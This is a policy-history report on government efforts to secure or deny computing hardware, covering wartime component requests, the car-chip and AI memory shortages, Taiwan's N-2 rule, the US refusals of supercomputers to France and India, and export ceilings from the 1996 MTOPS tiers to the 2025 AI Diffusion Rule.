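The United States needed Japanese components again in the Gulf War of 1990–91, this time quickly and in small quantities. Afterwards, American newspapers reported that Japanese suppliers had refused to put military orders ahead of commercial ones, and that the US government had needed foreign governments' help in nearly 30 cases. Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate.

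GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found no evidence of a refusal. From August 1990 to February 1991 the Commerce Department received 135 requests to speed up deliveries for the war. Only five came from American companies waiting for foreign suppliers:

| Who asked for faster delivery | From whom | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | American companies | 86 |
| Foreign companies and governments | American companies | 44 |
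| American companies | Foreign companies | 5 |

American rated orders have no legal force abroad, so the department had to rely on persuasion. In two of the five cases, the American companies settled the matter with their Japanese suppliers before officials acted. In another, an official called a Japanese supplier's representative in the United States. For the last two, the department contacted the Japanese and British embassies. In those two cases, the auditors traced the delays to production problems and poor communication between companies.

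The GAO's evidence is incomplete because its staff did not interview the foreign suppliers or governments, and the Pentagon had no central record of the requests it had handled. The Pentagon also knew little about the foreign parts in its weapons below the level of the main contractors and their immediate suppliers. The GAO had recommended a system for tracking these parts, but in September 1991 the Pentagon replied that the benefits would not justify the cost.

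Still, the figures fit a simple explanation. The orders were few, and both embassies represented governments that supported the war. Foreign buyers also asked for priority at American factories about nine times as often as American companies asked for it abroad, so allies had good reason to cooperate. A request for tens of thousands of AI processors for a commercial data centre would be much harder to grant, because it would delay many other customers and the host government might want the same chips.

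### Car chips from Taiwan

The shortage of 2020–22 was a much larger test of persuasion. When the pandemic began, carmakers cut their chip orders, and makers of computers and other electronics took the factory space. Car sales recovered sooner than expected, and by the end of 2020 carmakers could not get the capacity back. Most of the chips they lacked were cheap and made with older processes, but carmakers could not finish cars without them.

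In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua. He asked her to "underline the importance of additional semiconductor capacities for the German automotive industry" to TSMC, according to The Elec. Germany does not recognise Taiwan diplomatically. *Cooperation, Not Bartering* (2021), a commentary from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the letter highly unusual because ministers of the two governments rarely communicate. The United States and Japan also appealed to Taiwan for help.

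Taiwan's government passed the requests on. Wang had met TSMC's executives in December, and she called them again on January 24, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan chipmakers vow best effort to ease global auto chip shortage*. Her ministry asked Taiwanese chipmakers to "provide full assistance", but it did not order TSMC to displace other customers. TSMC told the ministry that its capacity was full and that it would give car chips priority if it could add more, as Kao and Lee (2021) reported for Reuters.

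Carmakers had little commercial leverage over TSMC, since car chips brought in only about 3% of its revenue in 2020. TSMC nevertheless said it would make about 60% more microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's individual systems, in 2021 than in 2020, though 2020 was a weak year for comparison. The ministers' diplomatic appeals may have helped, but TSMC was already in direct talks with the German car industry, and nobody has shown how much difference the appeals made. Shortages continued into 2022.

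The US government then tried to find out where the chips were going. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers around the world for data on stocks, delivery times and the largest buyers of each product. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had ways to compel companies that didn't respond. Taiwanese and South Korean companies worried about revealing trade secrets. TSMC replied by the November deadline but said it had not disclosed information about individual customers.

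The department published its findings in January 2022. Buyers' median stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' in 2021, so a short interruption at one foreign plant could stop an American production line. The department's main conclusion was that there were too few wafers, particularly for older types of chip. The survey made hoarding seem less likely to be the main cause of the shortage and helped officials see which industries were most exposed, but it gave them no authority over a plant in Taiwan.

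Governments eventually responded by paying for factories at home. Autoblog (2021) reported that Altmaier's ministry was already planning more state support for chip plants when his letter became public. Germany later agreed to subsidise a TSMC plant in Dresden, and Japan subsidised one in Kumamoto, which opened in February 2024. Companies that take Japan's subsidies must keep producing for at least ten years and be ready to increase production when supply is tight. These conditions give Tokyo some of the influence over a foreign company that Berlin lacked in 2021, but only over the chips that the plant can make. Kumamoto's first plant was not built for advanced AI processors.

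### The memory shortage of 2025–26

Memory became scarce again in late 2025, this time because AI companies were buying so much of it. High-bandwidth memory is made from DRAM, so it competes with phone and computer memory for the same factories. Micron has said that a given amount of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, a factory that moves 20% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory makes about 13% less memory in total.

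AI buyers have reserved a large share of the world's memory supply. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for DRAM production that could reach 900,000 wafers a month, a target rather than a firm purchase. Estimates at the time put that at about 40% of world output. The market researcher IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity. Breeze in Busan's *AI Is Reallocating the World's Memory Factories* (2026) describes how memory makers are dividing up scarce DRAM before new factories can open.

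Consumers are paying for much of this. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall by about 14%. The cheapest products are affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost. IDC forecast sales of about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Even the largest technology companies were struggling to get enough memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in late November, according to The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026).

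South Korean companies have also faced shortages. Seoul Economic Daily reported that the country's science ministry met on November 23, 2026, with AI chip companies worried about supplies of memory and other components. The industry asked for better communication between companies and a stronger domestic supply chain. South Korea has the factories, but its young AI chip design companies still compete with much larger buyers, such as Nvidia, for what those factories make.

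Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, warned in July that the shortage was becoming severe enough for governments to intervene for their own industries. He expected demand to far exceed supply through 2027, according to *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical* (Moon, 2026). He had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because a government order would limit whom his company could sell to, but the risk is real. By early December, neither South Korea nor Japan had publicly ordered memory makers to serve domestic buyers first.

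South Korea and Japan have both tried to increase supply instead. In late June 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, announced a plan to double the country's DRAM output within five years (Lin, 2026, *From K-Semiconductor to AI superpower*). Japan is subsidising an expansion of Micron's plant in Hiroshima. In 1987 Japan's MITI could reduce output within months because the factories already existed. South Korea's plan depends on new factories, so it will do little for anyone who needs memory in 2027.

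It could also lead to another glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes future overcapacity among the risks. The industry has moved from shortage to surplus many times, and the glut of 1985 badly hurt producers.

The United States has pushed memory makers to build new plants on its territory. In January 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they could either build in America or pay a 100% tariff. In the commentary *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure*, Lin (2026) warned that South Korea's 800-trillion-won expansion at home could bring more American pressure to build in the United States. A tariff gives companies a reason to move future production, but in the meantime it would make scarce memory more expensive for American buyers, much as the price floors did in 1986.

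### Taiwan's rule on its newest technology

Taiwan is under similar pressure over logic chips. Under what officials call the "N-2" rule, a Taiwanese company's foreign plants may use only manufacturing processes at least two generations older than the newest in Taiwan. The rule grew out of restrictions on chip plants in China, and Taiwan now applies the principle to plants in friendly countries as well. Large investments abroad need the economy ministry's approval, and in 2025 Taiwan's legislature gave the ministry clearer grounds to refuse one that would harm national security or economic development.

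Officials hope to keep research, engineers and suppliers on the island. Many Taiwanese also believe that other countries have more reason to help defend Taiwan while they depend on its factories, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Critics of the rule can argue that it leaves allies' supply exposed to an earthquake or a Chinese blockade, and that these allies will therefore try even harder to build factories elsewhere.

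How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation. Taiwanese officials described the required gap as one generation in early 2025 and as two (N-2) by the end of that year. TSMC's second Arizona plant, due to start production in 2027, will use a 3-nanometre process. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and planned to follow them with a 1.6-nanometre process. The Arizona plant will be two generations behind if the 1.6-nanometre process counts as a new generation, but only one behind if it counts as a version of the 2-nanometre process, in which case a strict reading of N-2 would forbid the plant. The government therefore has considerable room to decide case by case.

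The rule may not have changed TSMC's plans much so far. New processes need constant adjustment by the engineers who developed them, and most of those engineers work in Taiwan, so TSMC would probably start each one there anyway. The rule would matter more if the United States offered enough money, or threatened high enough tariffs, to make an earlier move worthwhile.

American demands have concerned volume more than particular processes. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan supply the other half. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that her negotiators had not discussed such a split and would not agree to it. Under a trade deal in January 2026, Taiwanese companies agreed to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. While a Taiwanese company is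 building chip plants in the United States, it may import chips free of the new tariffs, up to 2.5 times the capacity it is building. Once the plants are finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times their capacity. Lutnick then spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

Taiwan can accept much of this without breaking its rule, because N-2 limits how new the technology abroad can be, not how many wafers are made there. The delay still matters to the United States. The second Arizona plant could make wafers for processors like Nvidia's Rubin, and Washington could put its own orders first there, but by the time the plant opens, the newest AI processors may be moving to a process that only Taiwan has. TSMC made its first Arizona wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, and those still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

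## Withholding powerful computers from friendly states: France and India

For much of the Cold War, American companies built nearly all of the world's fastest computers, and the US government decided who abroad could buy one. It refused or delayed sales to France, a NATO ally, and to India, a democracy outside both Cold War alliances, because officials feared the machines would help design nuclear weapons. Computers were not scarce, since Control Data, IBM and Cray wanted the orders and could fill them. The two cases therefore show how a refusal affects a friendly buyer when no domestic customer is waiting for the same machine.

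### The directive of 1964

France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and then set out to build a hydrogen bomb. Weapon designers use computers to calculate how a bomb's materials behave in the instant before it flies apart, and better calculations can reduce the number of test explosions. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) ran the weapons programme and much of the country's civil nuclear research, so it had both military and peaceful uses for a fast computer.

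In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, set out American policy in the top-secret *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294). The United States would oppose any new nuclear force outside NATO's command and targeting plans. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a force under French control alone, so American agencies had to withhold help with warheads and delivery systems. The ban covered private sales as well as government exchanges. It applied to anything likely to have a significant effect on the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort, and to anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier. Officials could therefore refuse to sell a computer of modest technical value because the sale would look like collaboration.

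The directive did not mention computers, and officials soon had to decide whether it covered them. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk commented on two pending computer sales and on a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He urged quick approval of the uranium, largely because France was asking for it under a 1959 defence agreement and a refusal would look like breaking a promise. The amount also mattered little to the French programme. No agreement covered the computers, so Rusk wanted to know whether a refusal would hold France back enough to justify interfering with trade, and he asked for more time.

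The CEA was interested in two large American machines announced in 1964, Control Data's 6000 series and IBM's 360/95. The historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn writes in *Les supercalculateurs* (2013) that Washington refused an export licence in May 1965. Other accounts put the refusal in 1966.

In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed on a compromise in an exchange of letters. The civil side of the CEA could buy American machines, but the weapons division still could not. The civil side acquired a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The arrangement relied on the CEA to keep its weapons calculations off the civil side's computers.

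The embargo was narrow. Mounier-Kuhn counts 148 large computers of all makes in France by 1969, more than in any other country except the United States. Control Data alone had 32 machines there, seven of them from the 6000 series.

Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté* recounts that France tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1968. This was more than eight years after its first atomic test, an unusually long gap. Being refused computers may have contributed to the delay, but it was probably not the main cause. China took the same step in under three years with much weaker computers than France had. France was slow to find a workable design, and its plant at Pierrelatte did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1967.

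### Kissinger and the CDC 7600

President Nixon secretly reversed the policy on missiles in February 1970, after meeting de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought a more effective French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. American experts began advising France on the reliability of its missiles. The rule on computers loosened more slowly. A White House directive published by the State Department mentioned a "redefinition of advanced computers in relations with France" and gave officials until July 1971 to consider new ways of measuring performance. The weapons division still could not have the most powerful machines.

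In 1974 Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, told the French that Washington would consider a request for a CDC 7600 sympathetically. The Pentagon indicated that it had no objection, and France ordered the machine through a French affiliate of Control Data. But when the company applied for an export licence in July 1975, officials in three agencies balked because their only written guidance was NSAM 294 and the Debré–Fowler letters.

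President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing raised the matter with President Ford and Kissinger on August 1. Kissinger mentioned opposition in Congress and the bureaucracy, but he and Ford suggested that a sale might be possible "in conjunction with a foreign policy success", according to an editors' note to *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*.

In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Kissinger's aides Lodal and Sonnenfeldt then gave him three options. Ford could lift the ban, a major change with no obvious reason behind it. He could make a single exception for Control Data, but IBM would find out and protest. Or he could approve one large computer and let France choose the manufacturer, which the aides preferred. Fowler had cited the Limited Test Ban Treaty as legal ground in 1966. Its members promise not to encourage or take part in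 other countries' atmospheric tests, and the aides thought this gave little basis for blocking a computer.

Other officials wanted France to sign the test ban treaty or accept stricter rules on civil nuclear exports in return for the computer. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought the treaty was far too much to ask for one computer, and doubted that the sale gave enough leverage even to get stricter export rules. Kissinger rejected their recommendation to approve the sale, without recording a reason. He may have been following his general approach to nuclear aid for France, which was to "whet their appetites" with small concessions and keep the larger ones in reserve. French officials asked again that October, according to Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum for the Record by Helmut Sonnenfeldt, 'Conversation with Delpech'* (1975), and in November, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation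 between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

By the following spring Kissinger had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, which he signed on May 15, 1976, he argued that denying the computer would offend France over a project of great importance to it. The weapons division would have to do without the machine or improvise by combining several less advanced American computers it already had. A denial might also discourage France from cooperating militarily and keeping its nuclear tests underground. It would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". Because he was arguing for approval, Kissinger had a reason to play down any delay, but he still acknowledged that there might be one.

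He proposed an exception that left NSAM 294 in place. Ford would approve the sale in principle but tell Giscard only after satisfactory talks during a state visit that month. In those talks, the Americans would ask for closer cooperation on civil nuclear exports, including tighter guidelines on the sale of reprocessing plants. France was an important supplier of these plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a buyer could use the plutonium in weapons.

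The remaining difficulty was IBM's demand for equal treatment with Control Data. French weapons officials had approached IBM about a computer in 1974, and the US government had advised the company not to pursue the discussion. IBM then learned that Control Data was negotiating for similar business. Kissinger suggested that, after the state visit, the government tell IBM it would now consider applications for the CEA case by case. IBM could then compete for the order if France had not already settled on Control Data.

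Ford gave Giscard his answer on the computer before they discussed nuclear exports in detail. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* covers their meeting on May 17, the first day of the visit. They touched on reprocessing plants, and Ford suggested discussing the subject further the next day. Near the end, he brought up the computer, said there was still "an internal problem with IBM", and added, "I have made the decision." The memorandum does not show whether Control Data delivered the machine.

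France announced in December 1976 that it would stop signing new contracts to export reprocessing plants. The United States had been pressing for this in several ways, and no published document links the change to the computer.

Control Data delivered the first CDC 7600 in January 1969, and it remained the world's fastest computer until the Cray-1 arrived in 1976, according to the customer history *CDC 7600* (2026). Ford approved the sale that same year, so the United States gave up less, and France gained less, than if the sale had taken place in 1969.

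### Did the refusal cause Plan Calcul?

De Gaulle's government launched a national computer programme, Plan Calcul, in 1966. A popular explanation is that the refused licence showed France the danger of depending on American machines. A rival explanation centres on Compagnie des Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker. Bull had run into financial trouble, and in 1964 the American company General Electric took over about half of its business. The French government had first resisted the takeover, then failed to arrange a lasting French rescue.

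| Date | The French computer industry | American export licences |
|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Government rejects General Electric's first offer for Bull | |
| April 1964 | | White House issues NSAM 294 |
| Later in 1964 | Government accepts General Electric's investment | |
| May 1965 | French officials tour the American computer industry | Washington refuses a licence, by Mounier-Kuhn's dating |
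| July 1966 | Government approves Plan Calcul | |
| October 1966 | | Debré and Fowler reach their compromise |
| December 1966 | Government creates a new national computer company | |

Both events came early enough to have influenced the plan, so the dates are inconclusive, and the programme's products are better evidence. Officials aimed for a range of medium-sized business machines, the market that Bull had served. If they had mainly wanted to escape the embargo, they would be expected to have given priority to a very large scientific computer. They discussed a giant machine, the P4, but Mounier-Kuhn describes the idea as very vague, and nobody built it. The programme's largest computer, the Iris 80, was roughly comparable to an upper-middle model in IBM's 1960s range.

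Other European governments supported national computer companies without facing an American embargo. West Germany began subsidising its computer industry in 1967, and Britain helped merge its main manufacturers into ICL in 1968. France would probably have done something similar after losing control of Bull, even without the embargo on the CEA.

The refusal still seems to have affected the plan. The archival notes to *Plan Calcul* (2022) list a CEA statement on its computer needs from April 1966 and a paper on the "very large computer" from May, two months before the government approved the programme. Its first head, Robert Galley, had come from the CEA, and he later became defence minister and negotiated secretly with Kissinger for American nuclear help. The embargo gave officials like him a strong argument for public money, and it probably explains why a giant machine was on the list at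 all.

Plan Calcul worked mainly through the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), which the government formed from smaller French companies. The state committed several hundred million francs over the first five years and encouraged ministries to buy CII's machines. It had hoped that private industry would lead, but according to *Plan Calcul*, the state ended up as financier, entrepreneur and customer at once. The programme also created the computing research institute now called Inria.

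CII sold several computers, including a successful small one, the Mitra 15, but IBM remained far larger even in France. In 1973 CII joined a European venture, Unidata, with the German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips. Giscard's government withdrew CII from Unidata in 1975 and arranged for it to merge with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the French company that General Electric had bought. That year Giscard was also asking Ford for a Control Data machine, and after nine years of subsidies the French weapons division still had no domestic computer that could replace it.

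### India's Crays

India had a harder time buying American computers than France did. It had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and bought many of its weapons from the Soviet Union. But it also had a good civilian reason to want a supercomputer, since hundreds of millions of people depended on the monsoon and better forecasts would help farmers prepare.

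In the mid-1980s India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP for its weather service. After long negotiations, Washington approved a single-processor version in 1987, on condition that India did not use it for nuclear or missile work. India also accepted restrictions on who could use the machine, and these had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Stuart Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper report that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a fighter aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Indian press complained of American "highhandedness", while Cray cited the incident as evidence that the safeguards worked.

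The next sale failed. In about 1990 Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but for two years officials in the first Bush administration could not agree on how to prevent its use in weapons work. India withdrew in December 1992. Auerbach found the computer on the floor of Cray's Wisconsin factory. Its technology was 11 years old, no other buyer wanted it, and Cray was using it to test spare parts.

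India was already building its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which had its first PARAM machine running in 1991. The earlier dispute over the weather computer probably did much to start the programme, but the collapse of the Bangalore sale came too late to have caused it. Once PARAM was working, India could abandon the negotiations and still have a supercomputer.

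A Cray relied on a few very fast, custom-designed processors, while PARAM linked up to 256 small ones and divided each calculation among them. By early 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though much weaker than Cray's best. That figure somewhat overstates PARAM's power, because many calculations do not divide neatly into 256 parts. But a PARAM cost about $350,000, and 14 customers had bought one, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

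Cray's trade director, Lisa Kjaer, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. That competition was still small, since 14 customers paying about $350,000 each would have spent roughly $5 million in total, half the value of the lost Cray sale. Losing India as a future customer probably mattered more than the new competition.

Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that making India build its own machine had vindicated the policy. A country's ability to make a pistol, he said, was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. His argument is stronger for Cray's most advanced machines, which India could not match, than for the old one it had ordered. The failed sale also worked against Milhollin's own goal in one way, because the weather centre had to obey American rules about its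 Cray, while India could use PARAM for nuclear research or sell it to anyone it liked.

### Delay, substitutes and leverage

India succeeded where France had failed partly because the technology had changed. In the 1960s a country that wanted one of the world's fastest computers had to design nearly all of it, and very few engineers knew how. By 1990 India could buy ordinary processors and concentrate on connecting them. The first PARAM used transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed to be connected in this way. India had found a substitute for the American computer, but it still depended on foreign chips. A country that cannot buy advanced AI chips today is closer to France's position, because it lacks the component itself.

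It is harder to judge how much these restrictions delayed the two countries' weapons programs. The French weapons division waited about a decade for permission to buy a top American machine, but its scientists had other computers and also faced other problems. French law severely restricts access to records on nuclear weapons, so the best evidence about the embargo's effect comes from American officials who were guessing from outside. Nobody has shown how much either the denied Cray or PARAM mattered to the weapons India tested in 1998.

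Neither case shows that Washington gained much by bargaining over a computer sale. It approved the sale to France before settling what it wanted in return, and it negotiated conditions with India for so long that the buyer found an alternative. Competition between American companies also limited its ability to bargain, because allowing Control Data to sell was unfair to IBM unless IBM could sell too. General rules avoid this problem better than individual exceptions do, and in the 1990s the United States moved to limits that applied to whole groups of countries.

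Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. France was an ally with a mature weapons programme, while India was outside the alliance and had more to hide. The technology also changed between the two cases, and no similar country received every computer it wanted, so there is no comparison case. Historians know about these cases because presidents discussed one and a newspaper found the unsold machine from the other. Sales that Washington quietly approved, and computers that buyers never requested because they expected a refusal, left much less evidence.

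The most important difference from the present is that supercomputers were not scarce. When India abandoned its purchase, Cray lost $10 million and no American user gained a computer, so the displacement rate was zero. If the US government refused a licence for Nvidia's newest processors in late 2026, another customer would probably buy them. The refusal would therefore cost the seller much less than the lost sale cost Cray, and companies would have less reason to oppose it.

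## National ceilings on imported computing power

The US government took years to decide whether to approve sales of individual computers to France and India. In January 1996 it reorganised its controls around general limits, sorting countries into four groups and setting the computer speed above which buyers in each group needed a licence. In January 2025 it went further and capped the total computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped those caps four months later, two days before exporters had to start complying.

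### The supercomputer tiers of 1996

The 1996 system measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Officials assigned each country to a tier using six criteria, including its weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the limits:

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
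|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for buyers linked to military or weapons work |
| 4 | States such as Iran and North Korea | Sales effectively banned |

These limits applied to each machine. A tier 2 country could buy as many computers below 10,000 MTOPS as it could afford.

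Officials relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. According to the study, owners replaced their machines after about two years, and manufacturers then lost track of the old ones. GAO objected that the study gave no evidence for this and did not estimate what control would cost. GAO also found that Japan and Germany had similar controls, so Russia or China could not easily buy a new machine above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. Both could be right, since the study dealt mostly with resale and GAO with new purchases.

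The new limits cut the number of computer export licences approved by the Commerce Department from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. But exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, which was difficult in China. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress tightened the rules, and from February 1998 companies had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. That July, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over the Russian shipments and received an $8.5 million fine.

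Buyers could also add processors after delivery. In October 1996 the Clinton administration refused to let Russian weapons laboratories buy several American computers. One was an IBM machine rated at only 780 MTOPS, but officials worried that its owner could upgrade it to 7,000 or more, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. A laboratory could also connect many small computers into a cluster, much as India's PARAM connected small processors. Agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine.

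Ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as powerful enough for the US government to restrict its export. If the limits had not changed, exporters would soon have needed licences for ordinary office computers. The tier 3 limit for civilian buyers rose to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, under the *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*, and the general tier 3 limit reached 28,000 in August 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the general limit to 85,000 in January 2001. The 1999 revision had also moved Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Brazil from tier 2 to tier 1. The 2001 rule did the same for the remaining tier 2 countries, whose buyers could then get any American computer without a licence.

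A year later the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, which means it doubled roughly every 15 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify the latest increase. The computer industry disputed MTOPS as a benchmark, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), and by 2006 the government had replaced it with another measure.

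### Three groups and a cap on quantity

Limiting the speed of single machines is a poor way to control AI, because developers train large models on clusters of thousands of chips. In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which counted total computing power. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with high performance for their area. It also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced AI models.

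BIS exempted 18 close allies from most of the new licensing: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS kept its existing presumption that it would deny licences for China and other states under an American arms embargo, and for Macau. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, had a ceiling.

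Each of these countries, whatever its size, had the same ceiling of 790 million TPP of installed chips for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them afterwards. Each application needed a real purchase order, and a licence usually lasted one year, so a company could not easily reserve part of the ceiling for a speculative project. Chips that broke or left the country stopped counting towards the ceiling. BIS described no role for the host government in dividing up the total, so companies in a capped country would have competed to apply early.

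A separate exemption for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, provided the chips came directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS planned to track the ceilings by adding up the chips it had licensed, so its totals would leave these orders out.

A government could raise its country's ceiling by up to 100% by giving Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. A company could also escape the ceiling by becoming a "validated end user", which meant opening its security arrangements to American officials. There were two kinds of validation:

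- National validation gave a company its own allowance in one country. The allowance grew from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. Companies based anywhere outside the embargoed states could apply.
- Universal validation let a company based in the United States or an exempt ally build data centres in most of the world under a single approval, within limits on where it put its chips.

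Chips belonging to validated companies did not count towards the national ceiling, as BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). To be validated, companies had to meet requirements on cybersecurity, staff, ownership and supply chains.

### How many chips would fit under the ceiling?

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing the national ceiling by that figure gives:

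790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

A capped country could therefore have installed about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences in three years. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a single data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with about 100,000. The rule's other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
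| National ceiling, 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 |
| National ceiling with full government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company, late 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

By 2027, one validated company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all buyers there using ordinary licences combined. BIS set the company allowances to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The national ceiling was fixed from 2025 to 2027, so it would have covered a shrinking share of what a leading developer used.

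A Polish company that wanted 60,000 H100s in early 2025 could not have bought them all under ordinary licences, even if nobody else in Poland had bought any. If the Polish government had given the necessary assurances, the higher ceiling would have covered the order and left room for another 40,000. With national validation, the company could have installed 40,000 straight away and the rest from April, when its allowance rose to 60,000. It could also have rented computing power from an American cloud company with universal validation.

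Newer chips use up the ceiling faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only about 22,000 of them would fit under it. A cap on total computing power avoids one weakness of the MTOPS limits, because buyers cannot get around it by clustering small machines or waiting for faster ones. But someone has to count the chips from every seller and know who owns them. In the 1990s, GAO found that some exporters had listed resellers as the final users of their computers. The small-order exemption would have created a similar problem. Thirty companies that each bought their full allowance would have received about as many chips in one year as the national ceiling allowed in three. If one person secretly controlled all thirty, BIS would have had to discover this from buyers' certificates and exporters' notices of larger shipments.

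### Keeping computing power at home

American companies with universal validation had to keep at least half of their total AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 exempt allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Validated companies based in the exempt allies had the same 25% and 7% limits but did not have to keep half of their computing power in their own country.

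For an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s, those shares would have meant:

- at least 500,000 in the United States;
- no more than 250,000 in capped countries altogether;
- no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

Even the last figure exceeds the whole national ceiling. A capped country could therefore have hosted a lot of computing power, but mostly in data centres owned by companies from the United States or its close allies. Those companies would have decided whom to serve and at what price.

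The shares governed where the chips were located but did not restrict who could use them. A data centre in Texas could still serve customers in Warsaw, and BIS placed no new restrictions on using AI models through the internet. An American start-up would have had no priority over a Polish one in using the chips in Texas. The requirement would have kept tax revenue, construction work and physical control in the United States, and made it easier for the US government to take over capacity in an emergency.

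### The case for the ceilings

BIS justified the rule mainly on security grounds. Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy American chips. Officials believed that even exports to a trusted ally carried some risk of theft or resale, and that the risk grew with the size of the cluster. The ceilings would limit how much computing power could be stolen or resold in a country with weak enforcement, and the larger allowances would give data-centre owners a reason to improve their security.

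Officials also wanted the largest clusters in the United States or countries they trusted, so that they could study each generation of AI models before the means to train it spread widely. They accepted that American developers would need to build some large clusters abroad, and said that foreign companies could find uses for AI that American ones would miss. They published three years of figures to help companies plan.

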